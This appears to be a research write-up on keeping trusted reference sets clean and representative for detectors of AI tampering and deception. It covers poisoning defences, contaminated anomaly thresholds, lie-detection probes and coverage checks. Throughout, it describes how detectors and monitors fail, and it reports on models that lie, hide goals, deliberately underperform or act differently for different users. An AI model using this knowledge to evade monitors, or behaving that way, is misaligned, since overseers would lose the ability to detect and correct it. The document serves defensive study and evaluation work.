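People can be almost unable to recognise some kinds of manipulation. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) gave 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies sets of 1,000 small images. Each set contained 100 poisoned images, where an attacker had altered the image or its label to change how a model trained on it would behave. The study covered 16 kinds of attack, and three inspectors looked at each set.

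The inspectors missed about 8% of the images that had only a wrong label, and 11% of those with both a wrong label and an altered image. But they missed over 86% of the images that the attacker had altered slightly without changing the label. Flagging a tenth of the images at random would have missed 90%. If reviewers miss over 86% of the images altered this way, 3,000 checks that find none would only support an upper limit of 0.7% or more on their share of the set.

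Unnoticed tampering seems closest to the last group, because nothing about the example looks wrong. A developer can estimate s by planting tampered examples among those she sends for review, but this only measures how well reviewers recognise tricks that her own side could devise.

Inspectors also flagged 9% of the clean images. At that rate, an audit of 3,000 clean examples would produce about 270 false reports, each of which would need a second check.

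Even a very low rate of unnoticed tampering in a trusted set can be too high. At a rate of 0.1%, a set of 100,000 episodes contains 100 tampered ones. When tampering is so rare that a new case must outscore the entire trusted set to be flagged, one unnoticed tampered episode with a higher score is enough to hide it.

### How old tampering hides new tampering

Suppose a developer has 1,000 reference episodes and flags a new one if its suspicion score is among the ten highest of all 1,001 scores (the top 1%). She doesn't know that 20 of the reference episodes involve tampering. Her detector works well, so those 20 have the highest scores in the reference set.

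New tampering of the same kind is equally likely to take any place among the top 21. The developer catches it only if it ranks in the top ten, which has probability 10/21. She therefore misses about half of it, even though the detector separates tampering from honest work perfectly.

| Tampered episodes among the 1,000 | New tampering caught | False-alarm rate on clean episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% |
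| 10 | 91% | 0% |
| 20 | 48% | 0% |
| 50 | 20% | 0% |
| 100 | 10% | 0% |

The tampered episodes have pushed the threshold so high that there are no false alarms, which the developer might mistake for a sign that the detector is working well. If she flagged the top 5% instead, she would catch all the tampering even with 20 tampered episodes in the set, though the false-alarm rate would rise to about 3%. Contamination does most harm when the share of tampered episodes is higher than the false-alarm rate she is willing to accept.

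Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general version of this for conformal p-values. If the reference set has n₀ clean examples and n₁ contaminated ones, and the developer flags everything with a p-value of at most α, then

false-alarm rate ≤ α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F),

where F is the expected share of contaminated examples that score at or below the threshold. With 20 tampered episodes in the example above, F is 0.55, and the false-alarm rate is at most 0.1% instead of 1%.

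The result reverses if F is greater than 1 − α, which could happen if an AI made its tampering look very ordinary. If 100 of the 1,000 episodes involved tampering and had the lowest scores, the false-alarm rate could rise only from 1% to 1.1%. The bigger problem would be that the detector missed such tampering even with a clean reference set.

### Trimming and relabelling

The easiest fix is to delete the reference examples with the highest scores. This works in the example above if the developer deletes exactly 20, but she doesn't know how many to delete. If all 1,000 episodes were clean, deleting the top 20 would raise her false-alarm rate from 1% to 2.9%, because honest but unusual episodes would no longer count as normal.

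Checking the highest-scoring examples and deleting only the bad ones avoids this. Bashari and colleagues compared the two remedies on six image collections, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 1%. The normal examples were everyday photographs, and the outliers came from other datasets, such as handwritten digits and textures. Each cell in the table gives the number of outliers caught, relative to using the contaminated set unchanged, followed by the actual false-alarm rate.

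| Treatment of the reference set | 1% contaminated | 3% contaminated | 5% contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 1.00 (0.8%) | 1.00 (0.5%) | 1.00 (0.4%) |
| Every outlier removed (impossible in practice) | 1.17 (1.0%) | 1.55 (1.0%) | 1.96 (0.9%) |
| Highest scores deleted without checking | 1.66 (1.7%) | 2.79 (2.7%) | 4.16 (3.6%) |
| 50 highest scores checked, outliers deleted | 1.17 (1.0%) | 1.52 (1.0%) | 1.79 (0.8%) |
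| 50 random examples checked, only clean ones kept | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |

A clean reference set would have caught almost twice as many outliers as one with 5% contamination. Checking fifty well-chosen examples recovered most of the difference. Deleting examples without checking them caught the most outliers, but only because the false-alarm rate rose to several times the target.

The last row shows that a small clean set can be worse than a large contaminated one. With only fifty examples, no p-value can be as low as 1%, so the detector flags nothing.

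Relabelling depends on the detector giving the contaminated examples high scores. Johnston and colleagues suggest using anomaly detectors to find suspicious training signals for people to investigate or discard, but their detectors worked only on some tasks. Relabelling also depends on the reviewer recognising tampering when she sees it. This was trivial in the image test because the datasets' true labels were available. In the vault example, if the reviewer recognises and deletes only ten of the 20 tampered episodes, the developer will catch 82% of new tampering instead of 48%. If she recognises none, the threshold stays where it was.

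The proof that relabelling keeps false alarms under control covers at most α(n + 1) checks, which is ten for 1,000 episodes and a 1% target. Bashari and colleagues found that relabelling also worked with more checks than this, and they attribute this partly to nobody having designed the outliers to evade detection.

### What contamination does to the other methods

A classifier that predicts the truth and one that predicts whether all the measurements are good fit clean trusted labels equally well, but contamination makes the second fit better. Suppose 1% of the trusted examples are fake positives labelled "safe", and both classifiers are always 99% confident in their answers. The classifier that learned "all measurements are good" has an average cross-entropy of 0.010. The one that learned the truth has 0.056, because it disagrees with the label on every fake positive. Training therefore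 favours the classifier that the tampering fools.

When tampered examples get into the trusted set, their effect on probing for evidence of tampering depends on how often each trick fails, because training labels every trusted example "no tampering" and every inconsistent untrusted example "tampering". Suppose a trick appears in 100 trusted examples that nobody caught and in 1,000 untrusted examples where it falsified only some of the measurements. The probe's best estimate of the probability of "no tampering" for examples with this trick is 100/1,100, or 9%, so it still treats them as suspicious. But if the trick almost always works and appears in only 50 inconsistent examples, the best estimate is 100/150, or 67%. The most reliable tricks are also the most likely to get into a trusted set unnoticed.

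Dirtiness probing, which looks for positives that seem unlike the trusted ones, may be the most robust of these techniques. If all real positives looked alike and all fake ones looked alike, the probe would rank them correctly as long as the trusted positives included a smaller share of fakes than the untrusted ones. In the diamond data, that share would have to be below 20%, because 20% of the untrusted positives are fake. But actual examples are more varied, and a kind of tampering that was common in the trusted set but rare in the untrusted set would look clean.

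Contamination in the reference set distorts an anomaly detector's scores as well as its threshold. Suppose tampering shifts one activation by ten standard deviations. If 2% of the reference episodes have this shift, they move the mean and roughly triple the estimated variance, so a new tampered episode is only 5.7 estimated standard deviations from the mean. With 5% contamination, the distance falls to 4.0.

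Some detectors are even more vulnerable to tampered examples in the trusted set. If a detector compares each episode with its ten nearest neighbours in the set, about a dozen similar tampered episodes can make it miss new tampering of the same kind, however large the rest of the set is, because the new episodes will also have close neighbours. A detector that counts unfamiliar autoencoder features stops counting a feature once a single trusted example has activated it.

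Keenan and colleagues tested their functional attribution method on a backdoored image classifier, using contaminated reference sets. When 5% of the reference images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the basic method, which averages over all reference images, fell from 0.984 to 0.931. A version that uses only the best-matching class outperformed the basic method on a clean set but did worse on the contaminated one, falling from 0.997 to 0.878. This may be because the backdoor sends every triggered image to the same class, which concentrates the contamination there.

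Contamination with a different trigger had almost no effect, even at 5%. The harm therefore depends on the kind of tampering in the set. Keenan and colleagues used a clean trusted set in their main tests on language models, so these results may not apply to language models.

### How fast defences fail

Other defences against poisoning can fail much more suddenly. Zeng and colleagues tested five that rely on a small set of clean examples:

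| Defence and measure of success | Bad examples added | With a clean set | With the contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: share of poisoned images found | 1 in 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD: AUROC for recognising backdoored models | 10 in 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse: success rate of the attack after repair | 30 in 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| I-BAU: success rate of the attack after repair | 8 in 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% |
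| MW-Net: accuracy after training on data with random label errors | 20 in 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% |

One poisoned image made the first detector worse than guessing, while MW-Net lost only nine percentage points when a fifth of its trusted labels were wrong. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the results fit the idea that wrong labels do less damage than examples of the attack.

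Zeng and colleagues found that less than 1% contamination severely weakened only one defence, I-BAU, though they conclude that defences in general deteriorate dramatically at that level. Two other defences failed at exactly 1%, Neural Cleanse failed at 3%, and MW-Net declined at 20%. A developer would do better to deliberately contaminate her own trusted set, with any tampering she can produce, and measure how quickly her method fails.

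### Sifting out a clean subset

A developer can look for a smaller subset that is almost certainly clean instead of finding every bad example. Simple automatic rules for choosing this subset are unreliable. In one test by Zeng and colleagues, choosing the images closest to a reconstructed typical image of the class under attack gave a subset with no clean images, whereas choosing at random from that class would have given one that was 90% clean.

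Zeng and colleagues' method, Meta-Sift, splits the data into two parts and looks for the split where a model trained on the first part does worst on the second. A model trained on clean examples should have a high loss on poisoned ones. Trying every split would take too long, so a small network gives each example a weight based on the model's loss, and the method keeps the examples with the highest weights. Zeng and colleagues report that this produced completely clean subsets under a wide range of attacks.

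The method assumes that most of the data are clean and that bad examples are hard to predict from good ones. The second assumption is reasonable for an image of a cat labelled "truck", but it fails for a fake positive labelled "safe", because a model that learned only to check the measurements would easily predict that label. The method might also throw out honest episodes that are rare and hard to predict.

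*SAGE* takes the opposite approach and keeps the bad examples that reviewers find. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, argue that an inspection careful enough to confirm clean examples will also confirm some poisoned ones, which most defences ignore. Their method compares every unchecked image with a small set of verified examples of both kinds and estimates the probability of poisoning as

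sum of exp(τ × similarity) over verified poisoned examples / sum of exp(τ × similarity) over all verified examples.

The constant τ determines how much the nearest examples dominate. Suppose τ is 10, and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to one poisoned example and 0.6 to each of three clean ones. The estimate is then 87%.

The similarities come from a network that Han and colleagues trained on a separate image dataset, so the method fits no weights to the verified set and can work with very few examples. In tests with three attacks that use no trigger, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every setting and discarded less than 2% of the training data. Spreading the verified clean examples across the classes mattered more than having many of them.

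SAGE no longer needs a pure reference set, but someone must recognise the first few poisoned examples, which can't happen if every reviewer has missed the tampering. Later poisoned examples must also resemble the first ones in the network's features.

### Checks that fail independently

A tampered episode gets into the trusted set only if it passes every check. If three checks each miss 10% of tampered episodes, together they let in 0.1% of them when they fail independently, but 10% when the same tricks fool all three.

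Measurements of the same outcome often fail together. In the untrusted diamond programs, the diamond is gone 60% of the time, and a given measurement still looks good in about 29% of those cases. If the measurements failed independently, all three would look good in 2.5% of those cases, but they do in 17%. This shows how misleading it can be to multiply error rates, though Roger and colleagues set these proportions themselves, so they aren't evidence of how often real tampering fools every check.

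A developer can use two separate reviews to estimate how many tampered episodes both missed. Suppose the first review finds 12 tampered episodes, the second finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second review found six of the first review's 12, so it seems to find about half of all tampered episodes. If its 10 are about half, that suggests a total of about 20. The two reviews together found 16, which leaves about four undetected in the set.

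This estimate also assumes that the two reviews are independent. If some tricks fool both reviews, neither list contains them and the true total is higher. Using checks that require different tricks to defeat therefore helps. Weighing the diamond and inspecting it under a microscope are probably more independent than two people watching the same video. Choosing the check at random after the episode could also help, because the AI would have to prepare for all of them.

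## Testing whether the set covers deployment

Even if every label in a trusted set is correct, the set may contain few or none of the cases a detector will encounter in deployment, when people use the detector on new episodes whose correct labels they don't know. A developer can correct for kinds of case that are rare in the set, with a loss of precision, but not for kinds that are missing, because the set provides no evidence about how the detector handles them.

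### Kinds of case that are rare in the set

Suppose 900 of 1,000 trusted episodes are short and 100 are long, but 80% of the episodes in deployment are long. A detector is wrong on 1% of the short trusted episodes and 10% of the long ones, so its error rate on the whole trusted set is 1.9%. If its error rate for each length stays the same in deployment, its overall error rate there will be 8.2%.

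Importance weighting fixes this by giving each trusted episode the weight

w = share of its kind in deployment / share of its kind in the trusted set.

Short episodes get a weight of 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22, and long ones get 0.8/0.1 = 8. The weighted error rate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%.

The estimate now depends mostly on 100 episodes. Statisticians describe the loss of precision with the effective sample size:

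(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 1,000² / (900 × 0.22² + 100 × 8²) ≈ 155.

The 1,000 trusted episodes therefore carry about as much information as 155 episodes drawn at random from deployment. The 8.2% estimate has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 random deployment episodes.

The same formula shows which episodes to collect next. Another 100 long episodes would raise the effective sample size to 308, but another 10,000 short ones would raise it only to 156.

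Alarm thresholds need the same correction. If ten of the 1,000 trusted episodes trigger the alarm, the false-alarm rate appears to be 1%. But if nine of those ten are long, the rate is 9% for long episodes and 0.1% for short ones, which gives a rate of about 7.2% in deployment.

Weighting assumes that episodes with the same weight are otherwise alike. If long deployment episodes also involve a tool that no trusted episode used, the 10% error rate may not apply to them, and a weight based on length can't correct for that.

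### Kinds of case that are missing

If the trusted set has no long episodes, weighting cannot make up for their absence. Suppose a detector has an error rate of 2% on the kinds of case in the trusted set, and 30% of deployment cases are of other kinds. Its error rate in deployment can be anywhere from 1.4%, if it makes no errors on the other kinds, to 31.4%, if it is always wrong on them. A larger trusted set of the same kinds would make the 2% estimate more precise but would not narrow the 30-point range.

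If the set contains no episodes of some kind, the developer can often tell from how she chose the set whether that kind is rare in deployment or only missing from the set. If she drew 1,000 episodes at random from deployment and none was long, she can be 95% confident that long episodes make up less than about 0.3% of deployment. If she accepted only short episodes, she can't infer from the set how common long ones are. A set can also lack a combination of features even when it includes each feature separately. For example, a vault's records might include many long nights and several attempted robberies, but no attempted robbery on a long night.

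### What theory can guarantee

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound on how much worse a classifier can do after a distribution shift. Applied to a trusted set, it is

error in deployment ≤ error on trusted cases + D + λ.

D measures how different the trusted and deployment cases are for the kind of classifier the developer uses, such as a linear probe. Any two such classifiers disagree at some rate on trusted cases and at some rate in deployment, and D is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on trusted cases and in deployment that any single classifier of this kind could achieve.

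A classifier that learned whether the diamond is safe and one that learned whether all the measurements are good never disagree on trusted cases. If 10% of deployment episodes are fake positives, the two disagree on 10% of deployment, so D is at least 10 percentage points. If no other pair's disagreement rate changes more between trusted cases and deployment, and the truthful classifier is always right, then λ is zero and the bound is 10%. The classifier that learned the measurements has exactly that error rate, but the same bound applies to the truthful classifier, which makes no errors.

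The developer can estimate D without labels, because it depends only on whether classifiers agree with each other, but she needs correct labels from deployment to estimate λ. If the model's activations don't contain the truth about hard cases in a form a probe can read, even the best probe might be wrong on 25% of deployment cases, and the bound would be 35%. Assuming λ is small means assuming that the model represents the answer and that some probe can read it, which is most of what she wanted to find out.

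### When the trusted answers are nearly all "true"

In the science questions that Johnston and colleagues used to test anomaly detectors, over 99% of the trusted answers were "true" and over 99% of the test answers were "false". At most ten in every 1,000 trusted questions therefore had the answer "false". Weighting the 1,000 questions to match the test's mix of answers would leave an effective sample size of about ten.

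On these questions, the detectors averaged close to chance with Mistral and below chance with Llama. Individual AUROCs ranged from 0.34 to 0.64. Some detectors did badly even where the activations for Alice and Bob were far apart, which was rare on other datasets. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the shift in labels may have contributed.

The shift could push a detector below chance. In every typical trusted example, the model answers "true". On a test question where the correct answer is "false", it should answer "false" for Alice but "true" for Bob if the passage mentions the wrong answer. A detector sensitive to the model's answer would then rate Bob's case as more normal than Alice's. This can't fully explain the results, since Llama had the lowest scores even though it never learned to answer science questions differently for Alice and Bob.

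Weighting could not have corrected the shift in the questions about city populations, where "true" was never the right answer in the test. The detectors still did well with Mistral, whose activations moved in one direction from easy to hard questions and in another from Alice to Bob. EleutherAI suggests that the easy-to-hard direction may simply track the logarithm of the city's population. With Llama, the detectors did no better than chance.

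The detectors failed on product reviews even though there was no obvious gap in coverage. EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations at an early and a middle layer and saw no separation between trusted and test reviews, or between normal and anomalous ones. Coverage tests help explain failures, but they can't replace a test of the detector itself, because a large shift can be harmless and a detector can fail without a visible shift.

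### One name or many

Poor variety in a trusted set can also make a detector look better than it is. In the original quirky datasets, a detector could do well by checking whether the prompt said "Alice", without detecting anything about how the model reached its answer.

Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve and twelve Bob-like names. They compared the old and new versions using the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations. With the new names, detection improved only on modular addition and was much worse on many other tasks. This improvement is weak evidence, since Mistral had barely learned Bob's rule for modular addition.

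EleutherAI had expected one of its methods to work well with the new names. That method used the outputs of probes trained to predict the model's answers, and a good probe's output should not depend on whose name is in the prompt. The method's performance also got significantly worse.

In the experiment, the name no longer revealed the anomaly, but the normal test prompts also contained names the detector had never seen, so part of the drop may come from false alarms on unfamiliar names. A test with new Bob-like names but familiar Alice-like ones would help separate these explanations. Either way, if a developer's trusted episodes all come from one customer or one prompt template, her detector may have learned to recognise that customer or template.

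### Unseen tricks and broader stories

Roger and colleagues found much better generalization with their tampering detectors. They made eight versions of the diamond dataset, each leaving out a random quarter of the 76 hard action templates. On programs that used only the missing templates, the detectors performed about as well as on programs with familiar ones. They think this suggests that such detectors might catch new kinds of catastrophe in deployment, but they leave a detailed study to others.

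Their results with weaker models are less encouraging. The smallest Pythia model predicted measurements with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with at least 0.93 for the Codegen model in the main experiments. All the detection techniques did worse with the Pythia models, and the results depended heavily on which templates had been randomly left out of training, so a detector could look robust or fragile by chance.

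Roger and colleagues also varied the trusted set in the dataset of stories about an AI with a profit target. One variant dropped the requirement that trusted stories be in very simple English. The other counted any story without certain suspicious words as trusted, and also made the untrusted stories easier by removing outsiders who interfere and most business plans that sound like tampering. Two techniques, probing for evidence of tampering and dirtiness probing, worked reasonably well in both variants and solved the easier one, as far as the researchers could measure. Since the easier variant changed the difficulty along with the trusted set, it doesn't show how much the broader set helped.

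Three differences help to explain why these results are better than those on science questions:

- Roger and colleagues chose the missing templates at random, so the 19 missing ones resembled the 57 that remained. Johnston and colleagues trained on the easiest questions and tested on the hardest, which differ by design.
- The tampering detectors trained on untrusted episodes as well as trusted ones. These episodes had no true labels, but they contained many hard actions, so the untrusted data covered much of what the trusted set lacked. Most of Johnston and colleagues' detectors learned only from the trusted set.
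- Half of the trusted diamond programs were positive and half were negative, so detectors could not succeed by always giving the same answer.

A detector can perform poorly even when it has unlabelled data from deployment. Johnston and colleagues' best offline detector had access to the test questions, but it scored only 0.637 with Mistral and 0.386 with Llama on the science questions.

### Lies of another kind

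Research on lie detectors tests coverage more directly, because researchers can train a probe on lies that are easy to label and test it on lies that arise differently. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving replicated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

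Kretschmar and colleagues tested the same kind of probe on Liars' Bench, a 2025 dataset with a wider range of lies. It includes lies from models told to lie in the prompt and from models that learned to lie through fine-tuning. According to Cooney and colleagues, the probe and another type of detector performed close to chance in many of the dataset's settings.

Such failures are hard to interpret, because a model trained to say something false may have come to believe it or may only have learned to say it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 models whose written reasoning shows that they hold a belief they deny. One believes the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. It uses feminine endings when asked to translate a sentence into French. Others fabricate citations or deliberately underperform in mathematics.

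They compared detection on these models with detection of prompted lies on the models they started from. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers accepted, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Lies used for training | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted to trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Simple false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 to 0.75 |
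| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | Lies about which country a city is in | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 to 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | Lies about science questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 to 0.62 |

The linear probe has a balanced accuracy near chance but an AUROC of 0.75, so its scores still partly separate lies from honest answers, but its threshold is badly placed. Cooney and colleagues set each threshold so that 1% of answers to ordinary requests would trigger the detector. A new threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy, but the developer would need labelled examples of the new kind of lie to choose it.

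To find the cause of the drop, Cooney and colleagues prompted ordinary models to hide the user's gender. The linear probe and the unrelated-questions classifier did poorly even on these models, so they did not generalize to that style of lying. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, so its weaker performance on the trained models probably comes from the fine-tuning. A developer who tested only prompted lies would have missed that probe's weakness on the trained models.

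A detector that read the model's written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. However, Cooney and colleagues had selected examples in which the belief appeared in the reasoning, which favours such a detector.

*Telling FIBS* presents evidence that a much broader training set helps. Its training data contain 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, including deception games, misreported tool results and false answers to follow-up questions. An estimated 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

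The researchers tested whether probes trained on these transcripts could distinguish false denials of a hidden goal from true ones. They used seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and one of their own. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that underperforms in mathematics.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from the data. The new probes also read many layers and words, and they compare the activations after the model says "yes" with those after "no". When Cooney and colleagues trained their single-layer linear probe on more varied lies, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Broad data may help only if the probe is flexible enough to use it. The model's preference for "yes" or "no" when asked whether it had been truthful did about as well as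 the most flexible probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908.

Detection of sabotage by AI agents kept improving as the training set grew from 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts. But every training set drew equally from all 28 families, so this experiment shows the value of more examples within each family, not the effect of leaving some families out.

Results for the eighth model show a gap that more transcripts might not fill. When a prompt describes the user as a business customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards one company and denies doing so. It behaves normally for customers on the free plan. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, with a 2% false-alarm rate, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users.

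The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to a free user. If so, its denial is not a lie and the probe is working correctly. But an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would conclude that it was hiding nothing. The trusted examples and the audit both have to cover the circumstances where the behaviour occurs.

### Coverage that goes out of date

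New tasks are the easiest change to notice. If the AI that guards the vault starts using drones, the owner can see that no trusted episode involves a drone. Gradual changes are harder to notice because each month's episodes may look much like the last month's, even as they move steadily away from the trusted set.

An update to the model can invalidate a detector even when the tasks stay the same. The earlier vault detector reads one activation for the brightness of the lights and a second for the brightness of the predicted picture, and flags a Mahalanobis distance above 2.5. Suppose an update adds 3 to the second activation on every night, without changing how well the model works.

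| Night | Distance before the update | Distance after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted night (7, 7) | 1.41 | 3.26 |
| Trusted night (3, 3) | 1.41 | 2.15 |
| Trusted night (6, 4) | 1.41 | 1.27 |
| Trusted night (4, 6) | 1.41 | 3.69 |
| Bright lights, dark picture (7, 3) | 2.83 | 1.27 |

The old detector would now flag two honest nights and miss a suspicious one that it used to catch. A linear probe has a similar problem. If every activation vector shifts by the same amount δ, every probe score shifts by w·δ, so the ranking stays the same but the old threshold is in the wrong place. If the update changes what each direction represents, the ranking can also become wrong.

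Training against the detector causes a more dangerous kind of shift, because it favours tampering that the detector misses. Suppose the detector catches 95% of one kind of tampering, which makes up 90% of cases, and 20% of a second kind, which makes up the other 10%. It catches 87.5% of all tampering. Only the tampering it misses is rewarded, and 64% of that is of the second kind.

If the next round of tampering has the same mixture as the tampering that earned a reward, the detector will catch only 47% of it, and only 23% after another round. Its error rate on each kind of tampering is still the same as at the start. Real training might be slower or might discourage both kinds, but accuracy measured before training is a poor guide to accuracy afterwards. Cooney and colleagues list among their limitations that they did not train any models to evade their detectors.

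### A procedure for checking coverage

The following steps catch different problems, and a developer can take most of them before she relies on a detector.

1. Hold out whole categories. A random tenth of the trusted set will contain the same kinds of episode as the rest, so a good score on it says little about new kinds. The developer should remove one category at a time, such as a customer, a tool or a type of action, fit the detector on the others, and look at the worst result as well as the average. But every category she holds out passed the same rule for entering the trusted set, so this can't show how the detector handles cases that the rule excludes. A few categories are also weak evidence. Even if ten categories chosen at random all pass, up to 26% of categories could still fail, at 95% confidence.

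2. Train a classifier to tell trusted examples from deployment examples, using the inputs and then the model's activations. On held-out examples, an AUROC near 0.5 means it can't find a difference. If the two collections are the same size and the classifier gives an example a probability c of coming from deployment, the importance weight is c/(1 − c). In the example with short and long episodes, c is 0.89 for a long one, which gives the weight of 8. A value very close to 1 suggests that the kind is missing from the trusted set. This classifier can't show whether a difference matters, as the city populations illustrate. It also works much like dirtiness probing, so a high score could mean that an episode is unfamiliar, tampered with or both.

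3. Compare the balance of labels. The developer knows the share of "true" answers in the trusted set but has to estimate it for deployment. If a detector answers "true" for 95% of true trusted examples and 5% of false ones, and for 14% of deployment examples, then the share that is really true is about (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 10%. This assumes that the detector's error rates are the same in deployment. Canavan and colleagues suggest using rough labels from a weak classifier, such as a model's direct answers, to rebalance training data. They warn that those labels could follow a feature other than truth. Matching shares also can't show that the examples are alike in any other way.

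4. Verify a random sample of the least covered cases. In the earlier example, 30% of deployment was outside the trusted set and the overall error rate could be as high as 31.4%. If the developer checks 100 random cases from that 30% and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the error rate there is below about 3%. The overall rate is then at most about 2.3%. This is the only step that directly measures errors where the trusted set has no examples, so it deserves most of the budget for expensive checks. It can't reveal errors that the check itself misses, and it offers nothing where no reliable check exists.

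5. Refit after each model update. The developer should store the full text of trusted episodes as well as their activations, so that she can run them through the new model, fit the detector again and reset its threshold on separate trusted episodes. *Telling FIBS* gives some reason to think this can work, since other models wrote nearly all of the text on which its probes trained. But old episodes can't show what the new model will do when it acts for itself. Cooney and colleagues trained their detectors afresh for every model, and the detectors still did much worse on lies instilled by fine-tuning.

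6. Abstain where coverage is missing. The detector should return "unknown" for such cases, and the developer should decide in advance whether that means a human review or a refusal to act. A detector's own confidence is a poor guide to when it should abstain, since the probes that Canavan and colleagues tested were nearly as confident about political opinions as about mathematics. A limit based on the classifier from step 2, or on the rule that defined the trusted set, is safer. Neither can catch tampering that looks like a familiar, honest episode. Abstaining can also be expensive, because a detector limited to functions of up to four lines would return "unknown" for most of the code that anyone wants an AI to write.
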